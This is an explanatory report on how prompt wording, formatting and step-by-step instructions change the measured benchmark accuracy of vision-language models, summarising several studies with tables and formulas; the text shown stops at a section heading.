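# How prompt wording changes the measured accuracy of vision-language models

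## What an accuracy score measures and what a prompt contains

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Researchers test such models on benchmarks, fixed collections of questions with known answers, and report accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. The model receives each question with an instruction, called the prompt. The prompt can be as short as "Answer the question in the image", or it can tell the model to copy out the question, describe the figure, reason in order and finish with a single letter. The same model can score differently on the same questions under these two prompts. Companies choosing a model, regulators and researchers rely on accuracy scores, often without seeing the prompts that produced them.

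### From item to score

An item is one test question with its image and correct answer. An evaluation harness is the software that supplies the prompts, runs the model and scores the replies. *VLMEvalKit* (Duan, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes a free harness of the same name that covers more than 450 model configurations and 330 benchmarks.

The harness reads the question, the answer options and the image from a data file. A benchmark-specific function arranges them into a message, which is an ordered sequence of images and text, and the model replies with text. Answer extraction then turns this free-form reply into something a program can mark. On multiple-choice benchmarks, VLMEvalKit first looks for an exact match with an option's letter or content. If it finds none, it can pass the reply to a second language model, which picks the option closest in meaning. The harness then compares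 the extracted option with the correct one and marks the item right or wrong.

Even within one harness, two models may not receive the same input. A model's developer can replace the benchmark's message with a custom one for particular benchmarks. If a model accepts only one image, VLMEvalKit joins all the text and passes it on with only the first image.

Accuracy is therefore a function of five inputs. For a benchmark of N items:

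A(M, D, P, S, R) = (1/N) × Σ R( M( P(xᵢ), S ), yᵢ )

M is the model. D is the set of items, each with an input xᵢ (a question and an image) and a correct answer yᵢ. P is the prompt, which turns xᵢ into a message. S stands for the sampling settings. R is the scoring rule, which extracts the model's answer and gives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Each of the five hides some detail. A model's name does not quite fix M, because two companies can serve the same model with different limits on input length or with its numbers stored at different precision. S includes the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, the maximum length of the reply, and any reasoning mode, a setting that makes the model reason at length before answering whatever the prompt says. Since chance plays a part, one run gives only an estimate of A. Setting the temperature to zero does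 not remove the variation entirely, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), points out: the way a provider batches requests can still change the output. (The network brings together nine countries and the European Union.)

R can also be stricter or looser. VLMEvalKit has an optional mode that asks each multiple-choice question several times, rotating the options, and gives credit only if the model is right every time. With four options, random guessing gets a quarter of the items right under ordinary marking, but only about one in 256 under the rotating rule.

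The network's guidance separates generating outputs from evaluating them, and the formula can be divided the same way, since M, P and S produce the reply and R evaluates it. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks for language models, similarly divides the process into prompt, inference and evaluator. The division matters for prompts because a new prompt can raise accuracy in two ways. The model may solve more problems, or it may solve the same number but write its answers in a form that the harness reads correctly.

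A published score is usually reported with only M and D. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual report as a flat triple of model, benchmark name and score. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric checked in the paper, 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings needed for a re-run. The maximum reply length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. On 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outside evaluators had reported, developers supplied none of these settings and outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of them on average.

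Those figures count sampling settings, so they do not show how often papers omit the prompt itself. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) offers only the general judgement that most papers report results from one prompt and do not disclose the template. Leaving out the template can badly mislead readers. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) describe a language model whose two very different published scores on the same benchmark turned out to come from different harnesses. In January 2026 the US standards institute NIST announced a draft guide in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and wrote that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

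### The parts of a prompt

The word "prompt" has a wide and a narrow sense. For Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024), in *The Prompt Report*, a survey of prompting techniques, it is the whole input to the model, image included. Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025), in *Promptception*, a study of prompt wording in vision-language models, split the input into a question, a set of options, a visual input and a prompt, so that "prompt" covers only the instruction. The narrow sense suits the study of wording better, since it lets a tester hold the item still and change everything around it. What a tester can change comes down to six things:

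- System message or role: text that goes ahead of the user's request in a slot of its own, often a persona such as "You are a physics teacher".
- Background information: facts about the subject or the test, a formula sheet, or solved examples. Many people call this "context", a word that Schulhoff and colleagues discourage because it also means all the text a model is processing.
- Task instruction: what the model has to do, for example "Answer the question".
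- Instructions about method: "think step by step", or a list of stages to go through.
- Output format: a letter only, a fixed last line, a word limit.
- Arrangement: the order of image, question, options and instruction, and small matters of layout such as "A." against "Option A:".

*PromptPrism* (Jeoung, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of prompts, separates the arrangement of a prompt's components from their content. This is sensible because a tester can move a component without changing its wording.

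One sentence can belong to two of these parts. The baseline prompt in *Promptception* is "Answer with the option letter from the given choices directly". The words "option letter" set the format, while "directly" is an instruction about method that discourages written reasoning. Ismithdeen and colleagues call this the simplest prompt for the task, but it is a direct-answer prompt, meaning a prompt for the final answer only. A minimal prompt, such as "Answer the question in the image", contains no instruction about method, so a model may reason for a page or reply with one letter.

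### Two prompts for one item

An invented physics item, in the form of a screenshot, contains this text: "A string parallel to a frictionless slope holds a 2.0 kg block at rest. What is the tension in the string? Take g = 9.8 m/s²." A drawing below the text shows the block on the slope, and only the drawing gives the angle, 30°. The options are (A) 4.9 N, (B) 9.8 N, (C) 17 N and (D) 19.6 N. The tension equals the component of the weight along the slope, 2.0 × 9.8 × sin 30° = 9.8 N, so the correct answer is B.

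The minimal prompt follows the screenshot and consists of one sentence:

> Answer the question in the image.

The structured prompt, which names the stages the model must go through, comes before the screenshot. Its first sentence is in the system message.

> You are an experienced physics teacher.
>
> The image shows a multiple-choice question from a first-year mechanics exam. Exactly one option is correct. Solve it in this order:
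>
> 1. Transcribe the question and all the options.
> 2. Describe the figure, including every label and angle.
> 3. Reason step by step.
> 4. Finish with a line of the form "Answer: X", where X is the letter of the correct option.

They differ in at least ten respects.

| Respect | Minimal prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Role | none | physics teacher, in the system message |
| Background information | none | subject, level, question type, one correct option |
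| Task verb | "Answer" | "Solve" |
| Transcription | no instruction | stage 1 |
| Description of the figure | no instruction | stage 2 |
| Written reasoning | no instruction | stage 3 |
| Order of work | open | fixed, with the answer last |
| Form of the answer | open: a letter, a value or a sentence | one letter on a fixed last line |
| Place of the image | before the instruction | after the instruction |
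| Length and layout | one sentence | several sentences and a numbered list |

The minimal and structured prompts differ in several ways, and any of them could cause a gap in accuracy. Suppose a model gets the item wrong under the minimal prompt and right under the structured one. Perhaps it misread the angle as 60° under the minimal prompt, which leads to 17 N and option C, and describing the figure led it to correct the reading. Or perhaps it worked out the tension correctly both times but answered the minimal prompt with "9.8 N", which a harness that accepts only letters marked wrong. The structured prompt can also lower the score, because it produces a much longer reply. If the sampling settings cap the length, the reply may break off before the line with the answer.

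A tester who wants to know which change affected the accuracy score has to change one feature of the prompt at a time. This is difficult because some features depend on others. For example, a prompt can't set the order of work unless it names some stages.

### Three kinds of prompt change

Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's accuracy changes when the prompt changes but the test items stay the same. This definition covers any change to the prompt, but three kinds of change need separate treatment.

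A rewording changes the prompt but keeps its meaning. For example, "Answer the question in the image" might become "Give the answer to the question shown in the picture", or the image might move from before the sentence to after it. Only this kind of change tests robustness alone, because the model still has the same task and the same information. If accuracy changes by more than it varies between repeated runs of one prompt, the score depends on something the benchmark was not meant to measure.

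Telling a model how to work through a question changes the task, just as allowing scratch paper changes the conditions of an exam. Doing better with scratch paper does not make a pupil unreliable. Similarly, the accuracy gap between a direct-answer prompt and a step-by-step prompt, which tells the model to reason in writing first, measures how much written reasoning helps that model on those items.

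Adding information to a prompt can make a question easier. "Exactly one option is correct" rules out some replies, and "the angle in the drawing is 30°" would remove most of the visual difficulty of the physics item. Added information can also mislead. One prompt in *Promptception* includes the statement that option A has a 25% chance of being correct. With four options, 25% is no better than chance, but the statement singles out A.

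Ismithdeen and colleagues tested 61 prompts of all three sorts, in 15 categories. They include misspelt and badly punctuated instructions, requests for step-by-step reasoning, and an instruction to act as a careless student who overlooks visual details. If accuracy falls under the careless-student role, the model has followed the instruction. The drop counts as prompt sensitivity by the definition, but it would be odd to treat it as a fault in the model.

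These categories overlap. The format instruction "reply with one letter" also rules out written working, and a role such as "physics teacher" reveals the subject. Whether two wordings mean the same thing is a matter of judgement, because "solve" suggests working through a problem in a way that "answer" does not. Pure rewordings are probably rarer than robustness studies assume, so it helps to read the actual prompts before accepting that only the wording changed.

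### MMMU-Pro

Several experiments on prompts use the same benchmark, MMMU-Pro. Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe in *MMMU-Pro* how they built it from MMMU, an earlier collection of 11,500 college-level questions with images, in 30 subjects from art to engineering. To remove questions that models could answer without the image, they had four text-only language models try each question ten times, and dropped it if at least three of the four got it right in more than half of their attempts. They then drew 1,800 of the remaining questions, 60 per subject, and raised the number of options from four to ten. One model wrote the new options and another filtered them. Human experts carried out two rounds of review and discarded 70 questions, which left 1,730.

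Each item exists in three forms. In the 4-option and 10-option formats, the question is given as text alongside its image, though a few items have fewer options than the name implies. In the vision-only setting, the whole question, including its options, is inside a screenshot or photograph, and annotators varied the background, font and text size to imitate real use. This setting is the closest to the physics example above. The only text outside the image is the instruction, so the prompt is separate from the item, and it makes sense to instruct the model to "transcribe the question".

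The official MMMU-Pro score averages the 10-option and vision-only accuracies. Yue and colleagues ran a direct-answer prompt and a step-by-step prompt and reported the higher result, so the prompt used for the published score can differ between models.

Changing one part of a prompt can easily change another. In the paper's appendix, the step-by-step prompt also prescribes a fixed last line for the answer, while the direct-answer prompt does not, so the two differ in format as well as method. The appendix's pair of prompts for transcription isolates the change much better. One begins "Write out the multiple-choice question in the image and then solve it", the other tells the model to answer the question, and both continue with the same format line and the same request for step-by-step thinking.

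The wording differs slightly in a copy of an MMMU-Pro prompt file that a user uploaded to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. In that copy, the step-by-step prompt for the vision-only setting includes the instruction to write out the question, and the direct-answer prompt has the fixed last line too. Comparing these two prompts would test transcription and reasoning at the same time.

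Results reported under the same benchmark name can also come from different items. Ismithdeen and colleagues, for example, ran most of their models on the 4-option format, which does not count towards the benchmark's official score.

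## How far accuracy moves when the prompt is reworded or reformatted

Published estimates of prompt sensitivity in vision-language models range from under three percentage points to more than twenty. Much of the gap arises because studies define a change of prompt differently. Some researchers rewrite one sentence in a more formal style. Others add roles, hints and instructions to reason, and a few change the question so that a different answer becomes correct. *Promptception* covers enough of these changes to separate the effect of rewording from the effects of the others.

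### Ten models and 61 prompts

Ismithdeen and colleagues tested eight open-weight models with 1 billion to 38 billion parameters and two proprietary models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The multiple-choice questions came from three benchmarks. MMStar has 1,500 questions that require looking at an image, MVBench has 4,000 questions about videos, and MMMU-Pro was used mostly in its 4-option format. Because of the cost, they tested GPT-4o and Gemini on only 100 of the MVBench videos. Two of the 61 prompts refer to video, so they used the other 59 for the image benchmarks.

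All comparisons start from the baseline prompt, which asks for the option letter "directly" and comes after the options. To summarise a model's performance over many prompts, Ismithdeen and colleagues use a trimmed mean. They sort the N accuracies from lowest to highest, drop the lowest and highest 10%, and average the rest:

μ̃ = (1/(N − 2k)) × Σ Xᵢ, for i from k + 1 to N − k, where k is 0.10 × N rounded to a whole number

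With 59 prompts, k is 6 and the mean covers the middle 47. To compare prompts across models of different ability, they use percentage relative accuracy, the accuracy X under a prompt as a percentage of the baseline accuracy X_b:

PRA = (X / X_b) × 100

A change in accuracy can look much larger as a relative percentage than in percentage points. GPT-4o's score on MMMU-Pro rose from 53.5% with the baseline prompt to 68.0% with one of the step-by-step prompts, a gain of 14.5 points, or 27% in relative terms. The deviations of "up to 15%" given in the abstract appear to be in points, since that figure matches the gap between two answer-format instructions for Gemini on MMMU-Pro's 10-option questions (40.1% against 54.6%). Some changes in the appendix are much larger. For example, Gemini lost 40 points on the 4-option questions when the prompt told it to act as a careless student.

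Both summary measures hide some of the variation. On MMStar, the five prompts that left the most room for written reasoning gave GPT-4o and Gemini their five highest scores, so the trimmed mean discards exactly these gains. When averaging relative accuracy over the open models, Ismithdeen and colleagues left out every result below 80% of the baseline, as an extreme case specific to one model. This makes the open models look steadier in that average than they were. The individual accuracies are more informative:

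| Prompt (accuracy on MMStar, %) | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | InternVL2.5-38B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 53.5 | 51.5 | 68.5 | 56.0 |
| Option letters in brackets | 51.6 | 54.8 | 68.5 | 56.3 |
| Labels "Question:" and "Options:" | 51.4 | 55.0 | 68.3 | 59.1 |
| Instruction before the question | 53.0 | 53.9 | 69.3 | 57.9 |
| Misspelt instruction | 52.1 | 51.5 | 68.1 | 56.0 |
| Question and instruction in capitals | 53.9 | 51.7 | 68.1 | 55.9 |
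| Short instruction, different answer format | 58.4 | 52.6 | 68.7 | 56.3 |
| Long instruction | 57.8 | 54.0 | 67.7 | 54.6 |
| Detailed instructions as a paragraph | 57.6 | 54.5 | 68.9 | 53.3 |
| Detailed instructions as JSON | 58.0 | 54.3 | 66.1 | 54.1 |

### Open and proprietary models

Ismithdeen and colleagues' main finding is that open and proprietary models responded differently to prompt wording. Open models did best with short, plain prompts, and their baseline accuracy was nearly always higher than their trimmed mean. On MMStar, InternVL2.5-38B had a baseline of 68.5% and a trimmed mean of 67.2%, while the much smaller InternVL2.5-1B had a baseline of 50.0% and a trimmed mean of 43.6%. The few prompts that beat the baseline on average were almost as plain, with changes such as putting the option letters in brackets or moving the instruction.

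The baseline prompt was a poor choice for GPT-4o, which scored 53.5% with it on both MMStar and MMMU-Pro, against trimmed means of 55.5% and 57.8%. Gemini's baseline score was also below its trimmed mean on MMStar, but on MMMU-Pro it was higher than the mean, at 58.3% against 57.0%, so most of the other prompts lowered its score there.

The proprietary models also varied more. Ismithdeen and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of accuracy within each category of prompts and used the median of these values, 0.78 points, as the threshold for high sensitivity. GPT-4o and Gemini exceeded it in all 15 categories. Only six categories had at least five of the eight open models above it.

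Many of the prompts that helped GPT-4o are longer than the baseline, but length was probably not the reason. In a category of prompts that deliberately varies length, GPT-4o scored 58.4% on MMStar with the short version, 57.5% with the medium one and 57.8% with the long one. The short version is a single sentence that leaves out the word "directly" and asks for the answer in the form "Answer:" plus a letter. It already produced most of the gain over the baseline. Ismithdeen and colleagues also conclude that length matters little for proprietary models.

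They attribute the contrast to instruction tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns to follow requests. In their view, proprietary models get more of it and so respond more to the details of a prompt. The results for the careless-student role fit this explanation. The role cut GPT-4o's accuracy on MMStar from 53.5% to 28.3% and Gemini's from 51.5% to 20.1%, but InternVL2.5-38B's only from 68.5% to 64.9%. A model that doesn't follow the role keeps its accuracy and so appears more robust.

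However, the study does not test this explanation, because it neither measures how well each model follows instructions nor includes a pair of models that differ only in their tuning. InternVL2.5-1B was also highly sensitive, but Ismithdeen and colleagues suggest that its limited capacity is the cause and add that such small models follow instructions poorly. If both strong and weak instruction following can accompany high sensitivity, then high sensitivity is poor evidence of either.

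Ismithdeen and colleagues also ended many prompts differently for open and proprietary models, after seeing which answer formats suited each group. The ending for open models asks for the letter only, while the one for GPT-4o and Gemini usually asks for the answer on the last line, which leaves room for reasoning above it. For example, a prompt to explain the answer to a 10-year-old let GPT-4o write the explanation, but told open models both to explain the answer and to reply with only the letter. This difference alone could make elaborate prompts look useful for proprietary models and useless for open ones.

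It is probably not the whole cause, because the contrast also appeared with a prompt that asked every model, in almost the same words, to put the answer on the last line. On MMStar, this prompt raised GPT-4o to 62.3% and Gemini to 63.1%, while InternVL2.5-38B slipped to 67.1%. So some of the contrast is real, at least for these models. But only two of them are proprietary, and newer models have replaced both. GPT-4o's scores also exclude questions it refused to answer on safety grounds, so its accuracies under different prompts may be based on slightly different sets of questions.

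### The effect of rewording alone

Ten of the prompts keep the baseline instruction and change only its form or the layout around it. They relabel the options, add headings, move the instruction, misspell it, scramble its word order, put it in capitals or fill it with stray punctuation. These are rewordings in the strict sense. The lowest and highest accuracies on MMStar show how little of the total variation they account for:

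| Model | Baseline and ten rewordings (%) | All 59 prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.1 to 53.9 | 28.3 to 64.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.7 to 55.0 | 20.1 to 63.1 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 67.3 to 69.6 | 59.5 to 69.6 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 61.6 to 62.8 | 51.1 to 63.1 |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 46.1 to 51.3 | 28.7 to 51.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 54.5 to 59.4 | 50.9 to 59.4 |
| Molmo-7B | 53.3 to 56.7 | 34.1 to 56.7 |

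Under rewording alone, GPT-4o's accuracy varied by 2.8 points and Gemini's by 4.3. The eight open models varied by 1.2 to 5.2 points, so the contrast between open and proprietary models disappears on this benchmark. A weaker contrast remains on MMMU-Pro, where accuracy varied by 4.8 points for GPT-4o, 4.2 for Gemini, and 1.3 to 3.9 for the six open models tested.

For the open models, these differences are probably more than noise. Ismithdeen and colleagues ran these models three times on MMStar and found a standard deviation between runs of under 0.3 points. Still, 1.2 points is only 18 questions out of 1,500. For GPT-4o and Gemini, they set the temperature to zero and reported no repeated runs, so the differences can't be compared with the variation between runs.

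Four other prompts give nearly the same detailed instructions in different layouts. One is a plain paragraph, and the others use Markdown, YAML and JSON. Across the four, GPT-4o's accuracy on MMStar stayed between 57.4% and 58.7%, and Gemini's between 54.1% and 54.5%. InternVL2.5-38B ranged from 66.1% to 68.9%, and InternVL2.5-1B from 36.9% to 44.2%. So GPT-4o's gain over the baseline came from the instructions, and their layout hardly mattered. Qwen2-VL-7B lost two to three points with all four prompts, including the plain paragraph, which suggests that the extra text hurt it more than the structure did.

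This supports a narrower version of the instruction-tuning explanation. The accuracy of GPT-4o and Gemini changed a lot when the prompt was changed to request different behaviour, but only slightly when the same request was put in another form.

### Changes to the question and the image

*PARC* (Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite the questions and also changed the images, but left the answer instruction alone. It tested 22 open models from seven families on seven datasets. Six of the datasets show two images side by side and ask a comparative question, such as "Which animal has longer fur?", with "Left" and "Right" as the options. The seventh, MMBench, has one image per question and an average of 3.7 options.

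Guessing gets half the answers right on the two-option datasets but only 27% on MMBench. To make scores comparable, Schmalfuss and colleagues calibrate them against the score s_rand expected from guessing:

s_calib = (s − s_rand) / (1 − s_rand) if s is at least s_rand, and (s − s_rand) / s_rand otherwise

A calibrated score of 0 means chance and 1 means perfect. On a two-option dataset, a drop of 0.1 in the calibrated score equals five percentage points of ordinary accuracy. Averaged over models and datasets, the results were:

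| Change | Correct answer | Calibrated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.49 |
| Question turned into an instruction | same | 0.46 |
| Question made concise | same | 0.45 |
| Question made verbose | same | 0.42 |
| Image blurred | same | 0.46 |
| Image rotated by 90° | same | 0.44 |
| Image brightened | same | 0.39 |
| "Not" added | different | 0.39 |
| "More" replaced by "less" | different | 0.36 |
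| Antonym ("longer" to "shorter") | different | 0.24 |
| The two images swapped | different | 0.53 |
| The correct image replaced by one that loses the comparison | different | 0.33 |

The antonym and the replaced image lowered accuracy the most. Among the changes that kept the correct answer, the verbose question and the brighter image lowered it the most. The verbose question reduced calibrated accuracy from 0.57 to 0.53 on MMBench (about three percentage points of ordinary accuracy) and from 0.53 to 0.34 on VAW-States, a two-option dataset (nine and a half points). Turning the question into an instruction did not change average accuracy on MMBench.

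Schmalfuss and colleagues count all 11 changes as prompt variations, but five of them change the correct answer and so ask a new question, such as "Which animal has shorter fur?" instead of "Which animal has longer fur?" In the formula for accuracy, yᵢ changes along with xᵢ, so a lower score shows that the model is worse at the new question, not that it is unstable on the old one. A model that keeps a correct answer when "longer" becomes "shorter" is now wrong because of a serious failure of comprehension, which is a different problem from prompt sensitivity. On the two-option dataset NYU-Depth V2, the models kept their original answer on about two-thirds of the questions after the antonym change, and their accuracy was slightly below chance.

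Changing the correct answer can also change how easy it is to guess. If a question with three options has one correct answer, its negation has two, so the chance of guessing correctly rises from one in three to two in three. A raw accuracy of 70% would mean a calibrated score of 0.55 on the original question and 0.10 on the negated one. On MMBench, the models appeared to do better on negated questions until Schmalfuss and colleagues corrected for guessing.

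Their measure of consistency is the share of items on which a model gives the same answer to two versions of a question. It can detect changes in answers that barely affect accuracy. On NYU-Depth V2, turning the question into an instruction lowered average accuracy only from 65.5% to 65.0%, but about one answer in ten changed. The changes from wrong to right nearly cancelled out the changes from right to wrong.

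The steadiest models came from the InternVL2 family. Larger models did better within a family, but family made more difference than size. Schmalfuss and colleagues suggest that varied, carefully selected training data may be the reason, whereas Ismithdeen and colleagues propose instruction tuning. Both explanations come from comparing finished models, which differ in many ways at once, and the amount of training data for InternVL2 is unknown. Schmalfuss and colleagues tested no proprietary models, so their results don't show whether those are more sensitive.

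### One added word

Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity of Generative VLMs to Semantically and Lexically Altered Prompts*, found much larger effects from rewording alone. They showed a model an image with three captions and asked which caption was wrong. Two captions describe the image correctly in different words, while the third is worded like one of them but means something else. The 4,757 examples fall into five subsets by how the wrong caption differs, such as by swapping the attributes of two objects.

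BakLLaVA, an open model, received five versions of the request. One begins "Which of the three captions does not correspond to the image?" and another differs only in beginning "Which one of". On the subset with swapped attributes, adding "one" raised accuracy from 59.2% to 81.8% when the wrong caption came last, and by about 21 points when averaged over all three positions of the wrong caption. But on the subset with replaced objects, the same word lowered average accuracy by about two points.

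The order of the captions mattered even more. With one of the five wordings, BakLLaVA scored 30.6% on the subset with swapped objects when the wrong caption was in the middle, and 87.0% when it was last. The model probably favoured the last option regardless of what the captions said. An evaluation that always put the wrong caption last would have made it look very capable.

GPT-4o was far steadier on the same task. Two paraphrases of the request, both of which also allowed the answer "none", differed by between 0.5 and 3.9 points depending on the subset, once averaged over the three orders. Removing "none" as a possible answer made a bigger difference, nearly 20 points on the subset with swapped objects, but that changes the options and is no longer a rewording. (The paper's appendix prints the same text for the prompts with and without "none", so this comparison relies on the description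 in the main text.)

Dumpala and colleagues also tested BLIP, an older model that answered "yes" or "no" for one caption at a time. On the subset with changed relations between objects, its accuracy ranged from 12.0% to 18.6% across three ways of asking whether a caption matched the image. BLIP could hardly do the task with any of these wordings, and small shifts in its tendency to say "yes" may account for much of the difference.

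### Small effects, and why the studies disagree

At the other end of the range is a check in Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMPCBench*, a benchmark of flawed questions. Some of its questions contradict their image, for example, and others lack information needed for an answer. The benchmark's error-detection score is the share of flawed questions in which the model explicitly points out that something is wrong. A composite score, which ranks the models, also counts how well they diagnose and handle the flaw. To see whether their results depended on wording, Li and colleagues wrote a formal and a concise version of their prompt and tried all three on 300 items:

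| Model (flaws detected, %) | Original | Formal | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 55.3 | 55.3 | 52.7 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 30.7 | 31.3 | 29.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 18.3 | 20.0 | 19.7 |

The largest shift from the original prompt was 2.7 points, or eight of the 300 questions, and the composite score moved by at most 2.9 points. This is reassuring for the benchmark, but the test was limited. With 300 questions, a score near 55% has a standard error of almost three points from the choice of questions alone, so the test could easily miss a real effect of that size. It also excluded prompts that hinted a question might be flawed, which is the change most likely to matter. For comparison, raising the reasoning effort of another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from low to high increased its detection rate from 39.3% to 46.7% on a smaller sample.

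Some researchers try to average out the effect of wording. In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) tested four proprietary models on seven very simple visual tasks, such as counting how often two lines cross. They asked about every image in two equivalent wordings and reported the mean accuracy. Averaging reduces the influence of either wording but hides the difference between them. On the line-crossing task, GPT-4o scored 41.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 75.4%. A wording effect of a few points would not have closed that gap or changed the conclusion that the task was surprisingly hard for the models.

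The studies disagree mostly because they tested different ranges of prompts. Li and colleagues compared three prompts with the same meaning, while Ismithdeen and colleagues included prompts that asked for careless work or gave misleading hints. The two studies' results are close when only the ten rewordings from *Promptception* are counted. On MMStar, the largest shift from the baseline was 2.4 points for GPT-4o, 3.5 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and between 0.9 and 3.9 for the open models.

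The effect of rewording also depends on the model. GPT-4o showed no jump comparable to BakLLaVA's gain of more than 20 points on the same captions, and InternVL2.5-1B varied more under rewording than the larger InternVL2.5 models. The benefit of larger size seems to level off above a certain point, since Ismithdeen and colleagues found InternVL2.5-8B and InternVL2.5-38B about equally sensitive across all prompts.

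Scoring probably contributes too. In MMPCBench, three language models read each reply and judge whether it identifies a flaw, so a reply does not lose marks for an unexpected format. Multiple-choice scoring depends more on the reply's format. Several of the largest drops in *Promptception* occurred when small open models copied a placeholder such as "$LETTER" from the prompt and never chose an option.

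The evidence on tasks is weaker. Mathematics was the most sensitive to the prompt of the six skills in MMStar, and electronics was the most sensitive of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, followed by accounting. These subjects often involve calculation, so models may benefit from writing out their working. But economics was among the least sensitive subjects, and MMMU-Pro has only about 58 questions per subject, so one question moves a subject's accuracy by about 1.7 points.

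Ismithdeen and colleagues also found the least variation in MMMU-Pro's vision-only setting, where the whole question is inside the image. This is weak evidence that the prompt matters less with screenshots, because they tested only two models in this setting. InternVL2.5-8B scored about 23%, not far above guessing, so its accuracy could not fall much further. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained 12.2 points from a step-by-step prompt, compared with 7.2 on the 4-option questions.

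The MMPCBench figures are for models released in 2025, but they are not evidence that newer models are less sensitive to wording. The older models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro shifted by only two to four points when the rewording was comparably mild, and detecting flaws is a different task from choosing the right option. A fair comparison would test old and new models on the same items with the same prompts, with repeated runs of each prompt.

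## Asking for step-by-step reasoning or for the answer alone

In *Promptception*, the largest gains came from prompts that let the model write out its reasoning. Other researchers have compared step-by-step and direct-answer prompts on many more models and tasks. In these comparisons, step-by-step prompts mostly raise accuracy in mathematics and science but often lower it on questions that mainly require looking closely at an image.

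### How written reasoning helps and hurts

A language model usually writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It computes each token from the image, the prompt and everything it has written so far. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, write the two cases like this:

Direct answer: a = M(I, p_d, q)

Step by step: r, a = M(I, p_c, q)

M is the model, I is the image and q is the question. p_d is the direct-answer prompt and p_c is the step-by-step prompt. a is the answer, and r is the reasoning the model writes before answering.

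In the physics example with the block on a slope, a direct-answer prompt requires the model to go from the screenshot to the letter B without writing anything in between. If it can write first, it can state that the weight is 19.6 N and that sin 30° is 0.5, then multiply two numbers that are already in its text. Each intermediate result becomes input for a later step, so no single step has to be hard.

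Mistakes that the model writes down also become input. If it misreads the angle as 60° and writes that down, its later steps depend on that sentence as well as on the drawing, and correct trigonometry leads to the wrong answer, 17 N. A model that answers directly can also misread the image, but it doesn't write the misreading down and then reason from it.

Some evidence suggests that models use the image less as their reasoning gets longer. Jin and colleagues divided written reasoning into ten equal parts and used GPT-4.1 to mark where the text expressed doubt about its logic or about its reading of the image. Doubts about logic peaked around the middle, while doubts about the image declined throughout. Attention, the weighting that determines how much each earlier piece of input contributes to the next token, also shifted from the image towards the model's own text.

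This pattern alone does not prove the shift causes errors. A person solving a geometry problem also studies the diagram first and calculates afterwards, and Jin and colleagues found the same decline on mathematics, where written reasoning raises accuracy. More worryingly, when they hid the crucial part of an image behind a mosaic, the models expressed more doubt but still seldom declined to answer.

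If models fail mainly because they misread images, written reasoning should help only on questions where the model reads the image correctly but reasons badly. *See, Think, Use* (2026) tests this by sorting failed questions by cause. On questions about whether an object is present, a step-by-step prompt further lowered a Qwen model's accuracy on the items it had misperceived. On MathVerse, a set of math problems with diagrams, step-by-step prompting helped with the problems that a model could not solve even from human-supplied text.

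*Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) reports a similar pattern for medical images. Step-by-step prompts often lowered accuracy, and adding an expert-level description of the image to the input reduced the drop. This suggests that the errors came at least partly from misreading the image, not only from faulty logic.

### MMMU-Pro by model and by subject

Yue and colleagues compared a direct-answer prompt with a step-by-step prompt on MMMU-Pro. On the 10-option questions, the step-by-step prompt raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 42.7% to 55.0%. LLaVA-OneVision-72B gained very little, and VILA-1.5-40B became significantly less accurate. The models they tested date from 2024, so the size of the effects may be different for current models.

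Claude's 55.0% was the highest published score in that format. If the results table had listed Claude's direct-answer score next to the other models' best scores, Claude would have ranked fifth.

Yue and colleagues suggest that VILA had trouble following instructions and keeping to the answer format. If so, part of its loss of accuracy came from answer extraction and is not evidence of worse reasoning.

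They also broke down the vision-only results of two models by discipline:

| Discipline (accuracy, %) | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, step by step | LLaVA-OneVision-72B, direct | LLaVA-OneVision-72B, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 42.8 | 57.5 | 24.5 | 29.3 |
| Technology and engineering | 23.2 | 37.7 | 20.7 | 23.0 |
| Science | 38.5 | 46.7 | 22.6 | 23.9 |
| Health and medicine | 44.3 | 49.7 | 20.8 | 19.2 |
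| Humanities and social science | 57.9 | 60.1 | 36.6 | 32.1 |
| Art and design | 61.6 | 63.1 | 37.5 | 20.4 |

GPT-4o's accuracy rose in every discipline. It rose most in business and engineering, which involve a lot of calculation, and only 1.6 points in art and design. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy rose in the three disciplines where GPT-4o gained most, but fell in the other three.

LLaVA-OneVision's loss of 17 points in art and design is too large to be due to chance, since the four subjects contain roughly 230 questions. Yue and colleagues conclude that step-by-step prompting is less effective where questions call for subjective interpretation. That could explain a small gain like GPT-4o's, but it is unlikely to explain a drop to 20.4%. The step-by-step reasoning may have led the model away from answers it would otherwise have got right, or the model may have written long replies without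 a readable final letter, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two.

LLaVA-OneVision averages about 26% with the direct-answer prompt and 24% with the step-by-step one when disciplines are weighted by their number of subjects. Its published vision-only score is 24.0%, which appears to come from a step-by-step prompt, even though the paper's stated rule was to report the higher result.

### Tasks that mainly require looking

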